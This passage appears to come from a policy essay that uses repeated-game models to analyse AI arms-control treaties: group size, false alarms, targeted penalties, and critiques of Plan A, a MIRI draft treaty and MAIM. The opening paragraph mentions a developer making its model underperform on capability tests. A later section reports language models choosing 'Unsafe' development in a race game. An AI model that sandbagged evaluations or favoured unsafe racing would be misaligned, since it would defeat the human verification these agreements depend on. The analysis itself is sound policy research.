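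The states could also agree now on test results at which both would stop, which may be easier while neither is sure who will reach them first. A developer close to the line could leave its best model untested or make it underperform, so the agreement would need evidence about training as well as test scores. Inspectors should confirm both stops at the same time, so that neither state has to go first or gains by waiting for proof. Tying the stop to capability also avoids a fixed date that both sides can count down to. The treaty's expiry is another such date, so the states should renew the treaty well before then.

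The state that is behind may still refuse to stop, because stopping could lock in its disadvantage. The leader could promise to share the benefits later, but the follower might not believe that promise, for the reason Powell gives. So compensation would have to come before the stop, for example as a larger share of the permitted computing power or access to AI services that the leader could not easily withdraw.

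## Deciding how many states to include

The examples so far have involved two states. An agreement limited to the United States and China would leave out every other country with advanced laboratories, large data centres or the money to build them. Adding more states would bring in more sites that can set off false alarms, but any state left out may become a place to do what the members have forbidden.

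### What each extra member costs

Suppose each state sets off a false alarm in 2.5% of periods, and monitors catch a violator 30% of the time. The errors are independent, the gain from restraint is still 1.5, the temptation 0.7 and the discount factor 0.9. Any alarm suspends the limit for everyone.

With n states, the chance of a needless suspension is 1 − 0.975ⁿ. A breach by one state raises the chance of a suspension by 0.275 × 0.975ⁿ⁻¹, because the violator's alarm matters only if no other state has set one off. Substituting these values for p and q − p in the earlier formula, v = G − g × p / (q − p), gives this table.

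| States | Chance of a needless suspension per period | Likelihood ratio | Periods of suspension needed | Best value of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.9% | 6.4 | 2.3 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 11.9% | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 22.4% | 2.0 | 5.7 | 0.78 |
| 14 | 29.8% | 1.7 | 20.5 | 0.44 |
| 15 | 31.6% | 1.6 | no length is enough | none |

Ten states that never cheat would keep the limit for about four and a half periods on average and then race for nearly six. Each period, an honest member would face a 22.4% chance that the limit is suspended, almost always because of an alarm at another state's site.

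A stricter rule would suspend the limit only if at least two states set off alarms in the same period. With ten states, needless suspensions would fall to 2.5% of periods, and restraint would be worth 1.16. But a breach would then raise the chance of suspension by only 5 percentage points, so even a permanent suspension would not deter one. The rule would work if the states were more patient, with a discount factor of 0.95, but each suspension would have to last about 19 periods.

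Evidence about the members' combined activity becomes less reliable as more states join. In the monthly readings discussed earlier, which had an error of 10% of the limit, a state that exceeded its limit by 33% had a 95% chance of being caught. If monitors could see only the total for ten such states, the combined error would be about 32% of one state's limit. The same breach would then set off the alarm only 27% of the time, and the alarm would not show which state was responsible.

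Keeping the payoffs unchanged overstates how easily large groups can sustain restraint. If control in Gan's formulas is split evenly among five states, and one that advances alone still takes all of it, the temptation rises from 0.7 to 1.78 and the gain from restraint falls to 1.14. On those assumptions, the any-alarm rule can sustain restraint among three states but not four. However, many governments have no realistic chance of winning such a contest, so they would be much less tempted to advance.

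### Penalising one state at a time

Most of the harm from adding states disappears if an alarm leads to a penalty only for the state that set it off. However many states join, each has a 2.5% chance of setting off a false alarm if it complies and a 30% chance of being detected if it cheats, a likelihood ratio of 12. With the original payoffs, false penalties reduce each state's payoff by 0.7 / 11, or about 0.06 a period, so restraint is worth 1.44 whether there are two states or fifty. Restraint is worth more if the other states gain what the penalized state loses, as with the transfers of allowance described earlier.

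The accused state has to lose about 2.8 from the penalty, nearly twice what it gains from one period of restraint. The others would suspend the whole agreement only if it refused the penalty, as in the cartels' compensation schemes.

Attribution doesn't have to be perfect. If a third of the alarms set off by a real breach point to the wrong state, the violator's chance of a penalty falls from 30% to 20%. Restraint is still worth 1.40, well above the 0.78 that ten states get from collective suspensions. But the penalty would have to rise to 4.4, and a government penalized for another state's breach might not stay in the agreement.

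Even with targeted penalties, an agreement can hold eight states but not nine if control goes to whoever breaks out, as in the five-state case above. With nine, the penalty needed to deter a breach exceeds the value of staying in.

### Why large groups need separate evidence

The philosopher David Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows that failing to do his part means "the abandoning of the whole project", but he thought a thousand people could never manage it. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) turns this intuition into three results about games in which each player's behaviour is subject to independent noise.

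The first sets a ceiling on the temptation that any agreement can withstand, on average across its members:

average gain from cheating ≤ k × √(δ / (1 − δ) × C / N).

N is the number of players, and C is the most information that one period's evidence can carry about what they all did. The constant k depends on the noise and on the range of payoffs. If the evidence is a single figure, such as a market price or a world total of chips, C stays about the same as states join, so the ceiling falls by half when the number of states goes from two to eight. If each state is measured separately, C grows with N, so the ceiling does not change.

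The second result shows that the ceiling could not be much lower. Inspecting players at random can support cooperation with only slightly more information or patience than the first result requires. In the running example, if inspectors could visit each state in only half of all periods, false alarms and detections would both halve. The likelihood ratio would remain 12, and doubling the penalty would keep the value of restraint at 1.44.

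The third concerns punishments that fall on everyone together. These work only if the players' patience grows exponentially with the size of the group, however good the evidence is. In a large group, one player's choice rarely decides whether the group passes a collective test. Punishing only in very rare circumstances makes that choice matter more relative to the number of needless punishments, but then the punishment has to be enormous. The two-alarm rule above runs into this problem with only ten states.

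*Repeated Games with Many Players* cites a Quebec maple syrup cartel with more than 7,000 members and over 90% of Canadian production. The cartel checks each member's sales and can search a violator's premises, impound the syrup and ultimately seize the farm. It has the Canadian state behind it, whereas an AI treaty would need the accused government to submit to enforcement, or members able to penalise it from outside.

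*An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) likewise finds that large groups play almost as they would in a single round when the evidence barely reflects any one player's behaviour. These results concern very large groups, so the exact calculations above are a better guide for five or ten states.

*Institutional Structure and the Logic of Ongoing Collective Action* (Bendor and Mookherjee, 1987) compares ways to enforce cooperation in a group that faces the same dilemma repeatedly. In its model, reciprocity alone can sustain cooperation if members monitor one another perfectly. When monitoring is uncertain, reciprocity quickly becomes less effective, and rewards and penalties from a central body become relatively more useful. A hierarchy often works best, with reciprocity within small subgroups and central incentives across them.

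*The Long-Run Advantages of Centralization for Collective Action*, a later comment, corrects a mathematical error in the model and finds a stronger case for central control, because a headquarters can detect and replace its least able members. That argument doesn't apply to AI, since no treaty body can replace the United States or China.

### Small treaties and shallow ones

States also need a reason to join a treaty. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies this problem in environmental agreements, where a state that stays out still benefits from the others' restraint. In one of the paper's two models, states decide whether to sign. In the other, they interact repeatedly and can only use punishments that they would not jointly agree to cancel. In both models, agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource.

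As a simplified example, suppose there are ten states, and each one that holds back gives up 1 unit of benefit but provides 0.4 units to each of the ten, including itself.

1. Two states that held back would get 0.8 each for a cost of 1, so they would not bother.
2. Three would get 1.2 each, a net gain of 0.2. None of them leaves, because the other two would then give up as well.
3. A fourth state already gets 1.2 for nothing. Joining would add 0.4 to its benefit and cost it 1, so it stays out.

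The treaty gets only three members, although each state would gain a net 3 if all ten held back. If the benefit were only 0.11, no group smaller than ten would be worthwhile, so all ten would join, but each would gain just 0.1. So full membership occurs only when states have little to gain from the treaty.

Threatening to abandon a ten-member agreement doesn't solve the problem. If one state left when the benefit was 0.4, the other nine would each get 2.6 by keeping the agreement and nothing by abandoning it. They would want to keep it, and the state thinking of leaving would know this.

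Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, describes a "huge qualitative difference" between dilemmas with two players and those with three. He finds regional problems easier to solve, partly because they involve fewer countries and because neighbours interact more often. He also argues that compensation alone achieves almost nothing where an agreement has to enforce itself. Under the Montreal Protocol, payments made joining attractive to poor countries, but someone then had to ensure that the rich countries paid.

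The same protocol banned trade in ozone-depleting substances between members and non-members. Barrett explains that such sanctions can turn joining into a coordination problem, in which each state wants to join once enough others have. Members of an AI agreement could similarly sell advanced chips only to one another. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) later warned that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy, and proposed separate but linked agreements for different greenhouse gases. A chip ban would be more credible than most trade restrictions if the members were already the main buyers, because chipmakers would then give up few sales.

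The comparison with pollution is imperfect because a country that stays out of an AI limit might overtake the members, while one that stays out of a climate treaty gets cleaner air from other countries' cuts. The chance of overtaking the members gives a capable state a stronger reason to stay out, and it gives the members a stronger reason to bring that state in.

### Experiments with more players

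Laboratory markets also show cooperation fading as the number of firms rises. In *Two are Few and Four are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001; journal version 2004) reviewed earlier experiments in which firms choose how much to produce and ran new ones with two, three, four and five firms. They found some collusion with two firms, while markets with three tended to produce the output that theory predicts for competing firms. Markets with four or five firms were never collusive.

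*Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several later studies with similar results. Fonseca and colleagues (2018), for instance, found more collusion as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. Waichman and colleagues (2014) found more with two firms than with three, but the difference was not significant among professional managers. These comparisons come mostly from games in which players could not talk to or punish one another, so they are weak evidence about a treaty with inspectors and targeted penalties. Still, going from two players to four does seem to reduce collusion, even when every player faces the same rules.

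In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), language models played a version of the race game described earlier, in which rival companies choose between Safe and Unsafe development. In 180 races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time.

These figures provide almost no evidence about group size, because adding a player also changed the payoffs and the prompt's length, and the study had no matching two-player races. Pham and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Telling a model that its company's executive liked or disliked risk had a far larger effect, moving the Unsafe rate by 50 to 98 percentage points. When Pham and colleagues tested how well another model understood the game, it recalled the rules 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only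 22% of the time. As in the two-player version, the races offered no immediate reward for joint restraint.

### What excluded states can do

An excluded state could host a forbidden training run, for itself or for a company from a member state, with a small share of the world's chips. By the earlier estimates, a cluster of 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counts, could match the largest known training run in about five months. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only one would restrict non-members' access to cloud computing.

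Excluded states could also catch up with a frontier that members have frozen, as Gan's follower does. Koopmanschap and Barten expect more actors to become able to commit a violation as the computing power needed for one falls.

A single calculation can weigh the drawbacks of including states against those of excluding them. Suppose ten states could eventually reach the frontier. Each state left out of the agreement has some chance per quarter of starting a project that ends restraint for good, and joining removes that danger. Any alarm still suspends the limit for all members. The table shows the value of restraint averaged over the whole future, where 1.5 would mean that restraint never fails.

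| Chance per quarter that each excluded state ends the agreement | 2 members | 5 members | 10 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.37 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 0.5% | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 1% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 2% | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

With collective suspensions, a pair does best when outsiders pose little threat, and the number of members hardly matters when the chance is about 1% a quarter. Above that, it is better to include every state and accept the false alarms. If each alarm penalises only one state, including every state is always at least as good as a smaller group. At 1% a quarter, ten members then get 1.44, five get 1.00 and two get 0.85. The table shows only the direction of the trade-off, because nobody has estimated the real chance for any country and signing would not make every state safe.

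Some states may refuse to cooperate whatever they are offered. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022) prove in *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* that a large group can't sustain voluntary contributions if some members never contribute, even when it can direct rewards to those who do. Contributions become possible when the group can also penalise members who don't contribute. Members of an AI agreement could do this by controlling the supply of chips.

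### A core, a club or everyone

A small agreement is more plausible for AI than for greenhouse gases, which every country can emit, because advanced chips depend on a few companies: TSMC in Taiwan, ASML in the Netherlands, and three memory makers, two South Korean and one American. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory, with no alternative at comparable scale. They think that a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible for the next few years, and that members could halt new production entirely if tracking failed. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty objections.

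So a few governments could control how many new chips reach everyone else. This would not affect chips already sold, and their control would weaken as China developed its own production. Taiwan would also have to cooperate, but Beijing does not recognise it as a state and would not accept it as a party to a treaty. The chip controls would probably have to be a separate agreement, linked to the limit on training much as Barrett suggests for greenhouse gases.

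**A two-state core with linked bilateral deals.** The United States and China would limit each other's AI training, and each would make agreements with the countries its companies supply. Ten states would need nine agreements, rather than the 45 needed if every pair signed one. A false alarm in the Gulf could delay chip deliveries there without suspending the limit between Washington and Beijing.

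The core states must decide who is responsible for the partners. China would be unlikely to keep a limit while an American ally trained above it. But if each core state had to answer for every alarm in four partner countries, the chance of a needless suspension would return to 22.4%. Under the core agreement, a state should therefore be responsible for a partner's alarm only if it fails to stop chip deliveries or secure an inspection within a fixed time. This arrangement resembles Bendor and Mookherjee's hierarchy, but China would have to trust the United States to be strict with its allies.

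**A small club.** The core could admit other states that have frontier laboratories or large clusters. Expanding to five members would do little harm under collective suspensions (1.17 against 1.37), but growing much further would require separate meters and individual penalties. A club with one Chinese and four Western members would also worry Beijing, which could be outvoted on whether an alarm was justified.

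**A universal treaty** would have the most legitimacy and leave the fewest places to hide a cluster. Nearly every state has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and all three built nuclear weapons. A universal AI treaty that suspended everyone's limit after any alarm would be unworkable. A more modest treaty could require every state to register its chips and refuse to host undeclared clusters, but apply the training limit only to states that could exceed it.

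It seems best to start with the core, because that requires the fewest signatures and produces the fewest false alarms, and the core's control over new chips gives it time before outsiders matter. Other states should then join in order of capability, each accepting the training limit before it has enough computing power to exceed the cap. If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, the rate cited earlier, far more countries could host a forbidden run within two years. The core should therefore offer those countries terms of entry while they still depend on it for chips.

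## Judging three published proposals

Three published proposals for restraining AI all start with the United States and China, and they differ most in how a state would respond to a breach. Plan A lets each side destroy the other's newest computing power. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) puts a council of the two powers in charge. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on the threat of sabotage and needs no treaty. The calculations below use Gan's payoffs and the error rates invented earlier, none of which come from the three proposals.

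### Plan A: computing power held hostage

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people, from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends the deal at its centre, Plan A, but does not predict it. According to a critical essay, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, individual authors give the plan a 3% to 15% chance of happening. They also estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Spread evenly, that is about 1.6% a quarter, which is too low to give either state a reason to cheat under Gan's payoffs.

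*Executive summary: AI 2040 (Plan A)* describes a scenario in which each country first declares its computing infrastructure and the whole world then stops training new models, probably by restricting chips to inference. After long negotiations, training resumes under a rule called total research transparency. A researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, explains on the blog Planned Obsolescence that everyone could see almost anything an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, but model weights and customers' data would stay private. Outsiders could then check compliance by looking at the research themselves, and the rules would not have to anticipate every case. The researcher accepts that companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose a large part of its lead.

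Transparency would help with research on algorithms, where other monitoring is weakest because the work leaves few traces. But it covers only the laboratories that take part, and a hidden laboratory could read their results without publishing its own.

The plan's authors aim to cover about 99% of the world's AI computing power with declarations and monitoring equipment. The remaining 1% of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counts is about 200,000 chips, which by the earlier estimates could match the largest known training run in two and a half months. The authors expect some cheating. Their median estimate for a secret project is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone detects it, and they work through a case in which China builds one beneath a hydroelectric dam and probably fails. Their main protection is that declared computing power keeps growing while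 the agreement holds back better algorithms, so a hidden stock of chips falls further behind.

The extra chips make a hidden project less dangerous, but they also make an open breakout faster. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* reports an objection by the researcher Tom Davidson, who calls these chips "dry tinder" because states could quickly redirect them if the agreement broke down. That speed also shortens Gan's response window. The same document suggests that a version of the plan could limit computing power instead of algorithms, which would also be easier to enforce.

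Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to deter an open breakout. Each side could destroy computing power that the other had built since the deal, either through kill switches or because the data centres are within its reach. In the scenario, Chinese data centres are in Canada and American ones are in Mongolia. A state that destroyed its rival's chips would expect to lose its own in return.

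This response is fast, but its credibility depends on the size of the breach. Suppose each state's exposed computing power is worth 15 to it, equal to ten periods' gain from restraint. A state would sensibly sacrifice that much only to prevent a greater loss, so the threat might deter a bid for outright victory but not a training run slightly over an agreed limit.

### Between a phone call and destruction

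For anything smaller, the two governments would negotiate. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds in 2031 that its models may be able to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The general rule is that states ban practices "generally agreed to be unsafe by a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)".

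*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes this passage and asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". It objects that an agreement ought to leave less to brute bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do. Governments would hesitate to expose their economies to each other without knowing how they would settle disputes.

Adding the missing inspection step would more than double the agreement's value. With a 5% false-alarm rate and a discount factor of 0.9, the agreement would be worth 0.57 a period to each state if the first alarm led straight to mutual destruction. If an inspection first cleared nine out of ten false alarms, as in the earlier example, the agreement would be worth 1.37, even with mutual destruction kept as a last resort.

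One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better idea. The author thought transparency plus the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation, even if governments had to work out each dispute as it arose. The critic answered that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show both sides that missiles are in the air. Evidence that AI is getting out of hand would be less clear, more like a panel of experts who disagree. A government might also destroy the chips for an unrelated reason, such as its own economy depending on them less.

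The critic seems to have the stronger argument about evidence. Even with perfect meters, someone must decide whether a discrepancy is an accounting error, or whether a company's safety argument is sound. The proposal itself describes several hypothetical failures in which the monitoring works but officials explain away its findings. Incentives can make deliberate cheating unprofitable, but they can't stop an honest government from misinterpreting the evidence.

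*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes a different objection, that inspection can show whether a state has kept its promise but gives it no reason to keep accepting the deal as power shifts. Plan A would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would resist. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing. The essay adds that exposed data centres could encourage a state to strike first because, unlike nuclear submarines, they would not survive an attack.

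Gan's model partly supports this. Helping the follower catch up strengthens its reason to comply, since the follower is usually the first to gain from cheating. But in the model's main example, a follower with as much computing power as the leader could overtake it so quickly that no affordable monitoring would deter a breakout. When asked about China's motives, Gan replied that whichever side is falling behind has more reason to want a deal. A deal needs both sides, and this explains only why the one falling behind might sign.

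A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that China would benefit from signing the agreement and running a covert project, even if the project failed, because signing would slow the United States. Signing would also slow China's declared laboratories, though they would lose less if they were behind and could copy American research.

Near a breakthrough, the plan forbids using automated AI research to accelerate development rapidly. In the scenario, the participating governments also pause development at one point and keep publicly released models bad at AI research. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic feared that open publication would spread an algorithm efficient enough to need no large data centre, and wanted legal limits on sharing such ideas. An author was open to stricter rules if governments would support them, but worried that such rules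 would make it harder for the public to judge risks. Secrecy would not solve the problem either because, as another participant pointed out, if only the two governments knew the algorithm, each could run it without the other's knowledge.

### A treaty with two vetoes

The fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) supply the treaty text and numbers that Plan A mostly leaves out. Scher and colleagues call the numbers their best guesses and say the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

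Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either can refuse. Under Article V, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s has to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

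The definitions close some of the gaps described earlier. A state must count operations at 16-bit precision or in the format it used, whichever total is higher, so it can't halve its total by changing formats. "Training" includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. The treaty also covers research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Interviews, whistleblowers and auditors inside high-risk organisations would help to check compliance with this part.

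The treaty depends heavily on that research ban. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, in about four years 16 unmonitored chips could achieve in a week what requires a forbidden run today. With the tenfold annual reduction cited earlier, they could do so in two years.

The draft has no tolerance band and nothing like the test ban's "whoops" clause. Scher and colleagues instead set the limit below the level they think dangerous, partly to leave room for better algorithms. That margin is sensible protection against a large advance, but it doesn't help a state that exceeds the limit by mistake. Article II provides that unauthorised development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

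Such mistakes seem likely. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 10,000 chips are relatively easy to find, that clusters of 1,000 may or may not be, and that those below 100 may be quite hard to find. A government that searched honestly could therefore miss a company with 50 chips and be in breach. If it later discovers a forbidden run, its one way to remedy the breach is to report and stop the run, as the treaty requires. The run can resume only with the approval of the treaty's technical body. This gives states more reason to admit fault than a rule that treats all breaches alike, provided other states accept the report as honest.

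A state has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain. If that fails, the accuser can turn to an Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China. Article III requires consensus among members for all "proactive Executive Council decisions", and Article X specifically requires it for challenge inspections of suspected sites.

If the United States suspected a site in China, China could block the inspection. Scher and colleagues say they modelled these visits on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty gives an accused state no such veto. Once both powers agree, the draft requires access within 24 hours, which is faster than under the convention. It allows up to 20 inspections a year in each country.

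A finding of violation probably needs the same consensus. The Council can then order closer monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". The loss of hardware would work like the penance described earlier, so it would be credible against most countries, but the two countries most capable of a breakout could each veto it.

Neither of them could veto an attack. Article XII lets any member take Protective Actions on "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes. They are a last resort, and except in emergencies a state should try measures such as sanctions first. The attacker must publicly explain its purpose, and other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action. The Council reviews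 the attack afterwards, but an attacker that sits on the Council could presumably block a finding against itself.

Together, the draft's provisions require a superpower to get its rival's consent to inspect a suspicious building but not to destroy it, an odd result that Scher and colleagues may not have intended. When the evidence is ambiguous, this makes the safer step harder to take. The simplest fix would be to let either power demand inspections, with a yearly limit to discourage abuse.

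Under the draft, a breach by one state also does not free the other from the limit, which rules out the response that most of the theory relies on. This prevents joint suspensions and the harm they would do after a false alarm. A state that wants to be free of the limit has to withdraw under Article XV. It can withdraw if extraordinary events have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country", but it has to give 12 months' notice, which is as long as the entire response window at the start of Gan's example. During that year it must send its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment out of the country or make them unusable, and it can still face Protective Actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond what they found in earlier treaties. It is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing complying with them after deciding that the other had cheated.

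They mention a firmer alternative, in which American and Chinese officials install kill switches in each other's clusters, but leave it out of the treaty text. The treaty could therefore work well against smaller countries, but it offers few options between a complaint and an attack when its two largest members are in a dispute.

The draft is clearer about returning to normal. Protective Actions must end when the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, when the target surrenders or destroys the relevant chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat is over.

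The draft treaty also prepares for a near breakthrough better than most of the theory does. The head of the technical body can tighten limits immediately for 30 days, after which the Council must approve the change. If inspectors can't tell what a cluster is doing, its owner must switch it off. The Council may cap yearly production of AI chips, which would make the response window shrink more slowly, whereas growth under Plan A would make it shrink faster. Scher and colleagues admit that a breakout would take less time if states keep their existing chips, but might take a decade or more if they dismantled both the chips and the factories. They also foresee that leaders might weigh the danger of someone else's covert project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. The draft's only provision for that situation is the threat of force.

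### Sabotage without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in 2025. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once led Google, and Wang was then the head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that rivals will sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, and that states will be discouraged from trying because they expect this. The sabotage could range from secretly degrading a training run to striking data centres. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position. They advise governments to make their escalation steps clear and to build data centres away from cities.

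MAIM needs no inspectors, council or consent, because each state gathers intelligence, judges it and acts on its own. Sabotage hurts only the suspected state, so it avoids the main weakness of a joint suspension, which hurts both sides. A state that expects to lose everything also has a strong motive to carry out the sabotage.

A false alarm, however, means an attack on a state that did nothing forbidden. At the earlier rates of 5% for false alarms and 32% for detection, an alarm would raise a government's suspicion from 5% to only about 25%, so about three out of four such attacks would hit an innocent project. If each government reviewed its evidence about the other every quarter, two states that never made a bid for dominance could expect a mistaken attack about once every two and a half years. To be 95% sure before striking, a government that started with a 5% suspicion would need evidence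 361 times as likely to come from a real bid as from ordinary work. A good meter at a declared site might provide that evidence, but MAIM gives no state a right to install one.

The victim would also know that it was innocent, so it would see an unprovoked attack, as B does in the smelter example, and might retaliate. Using only the mildest sabotage reduces that danger but weakens deterrence. A laboratory whose training run keeps failing may blame its own engineers, and a government that doesn't know it has been punished has no reason to change its behaviour.

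In 2025, RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubted that states could reliably identify or disable a rival's decisive project, and warned that trying could lead to escalation. David Abecassis, who later worked on the MIRI treaty, argued the same year that automated AI research was too late a threshold for threatening sabotage, because it might be hard to see and leave too little time to respond. He wanted an earlier and clearer threshold. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has never required perfect surveillance or a perfectly sharp threshold, and that rivals could improve both by talking to each other.

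The reply is fair for a huge project that many spies can observe. It is less convincing for a gradual advance, where a vague threshold makes each side guess how far it can go and how soon it will be attacked. If both governments agreed on a line and a shared way to check it, they would remove much of that uncertainty, but MAIM would then be close to a treaty enforced by sabotage. Article XII of the MIRI draft already takes that form.

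### The three proposals compared

Entries marked "inferred" are judgements drawn from the tests above. The other entries follow the proposals or published accounts of them.

| Question | Plan A | MIRI draft treaty | MAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do states observe? | About 99% of AI computing power; nearly all declared research | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, chip production, training runs, researchers | Whatever their intelligence agencies can find |
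| What counts as a breach? | Hiding computing power; practices that governments agree to ban case by case | Training above 10²⁴ operations, undeclared clusters, prohibited research | An aggressive bid for sole dominance; no measured line |
| How much slack is there? | About 1% of computing power (inferred) | Low limits, but silent on measurement error | Silent |
| Who decides? | Governments, according to their bargaining power | The United States and China by consensus; any member alone for Protective Actions | Each state alone |
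| What is the response? | Bargaining, then mutual destruction of newer computing power | Explanation, inspection, loss of hardware, sanctions, then sabotage or force | Sabotage, from covert interference to strikes |
| Would a state carry it out? | Only against a very large breach (inferred) | Probably against smaller states; doubtful between the two largest (inferred) | Likely if defeat seems near; doubtful on weak evidence (inferred) |
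| How does restraint resume? | By negotiation after the opening pause; after destruction, only once states rebuild trust and chips (inferred) | Force ends when the forbidden work stops or the chips are gone | Silent |
| What happens near a breakthrough? | Limits on automated AI research; further pauses by agreement | Emergency limits for 30 days, shutdown of clusters that inspectors can't verify, possible cap on chip production | Sabotage before the project succeeds |
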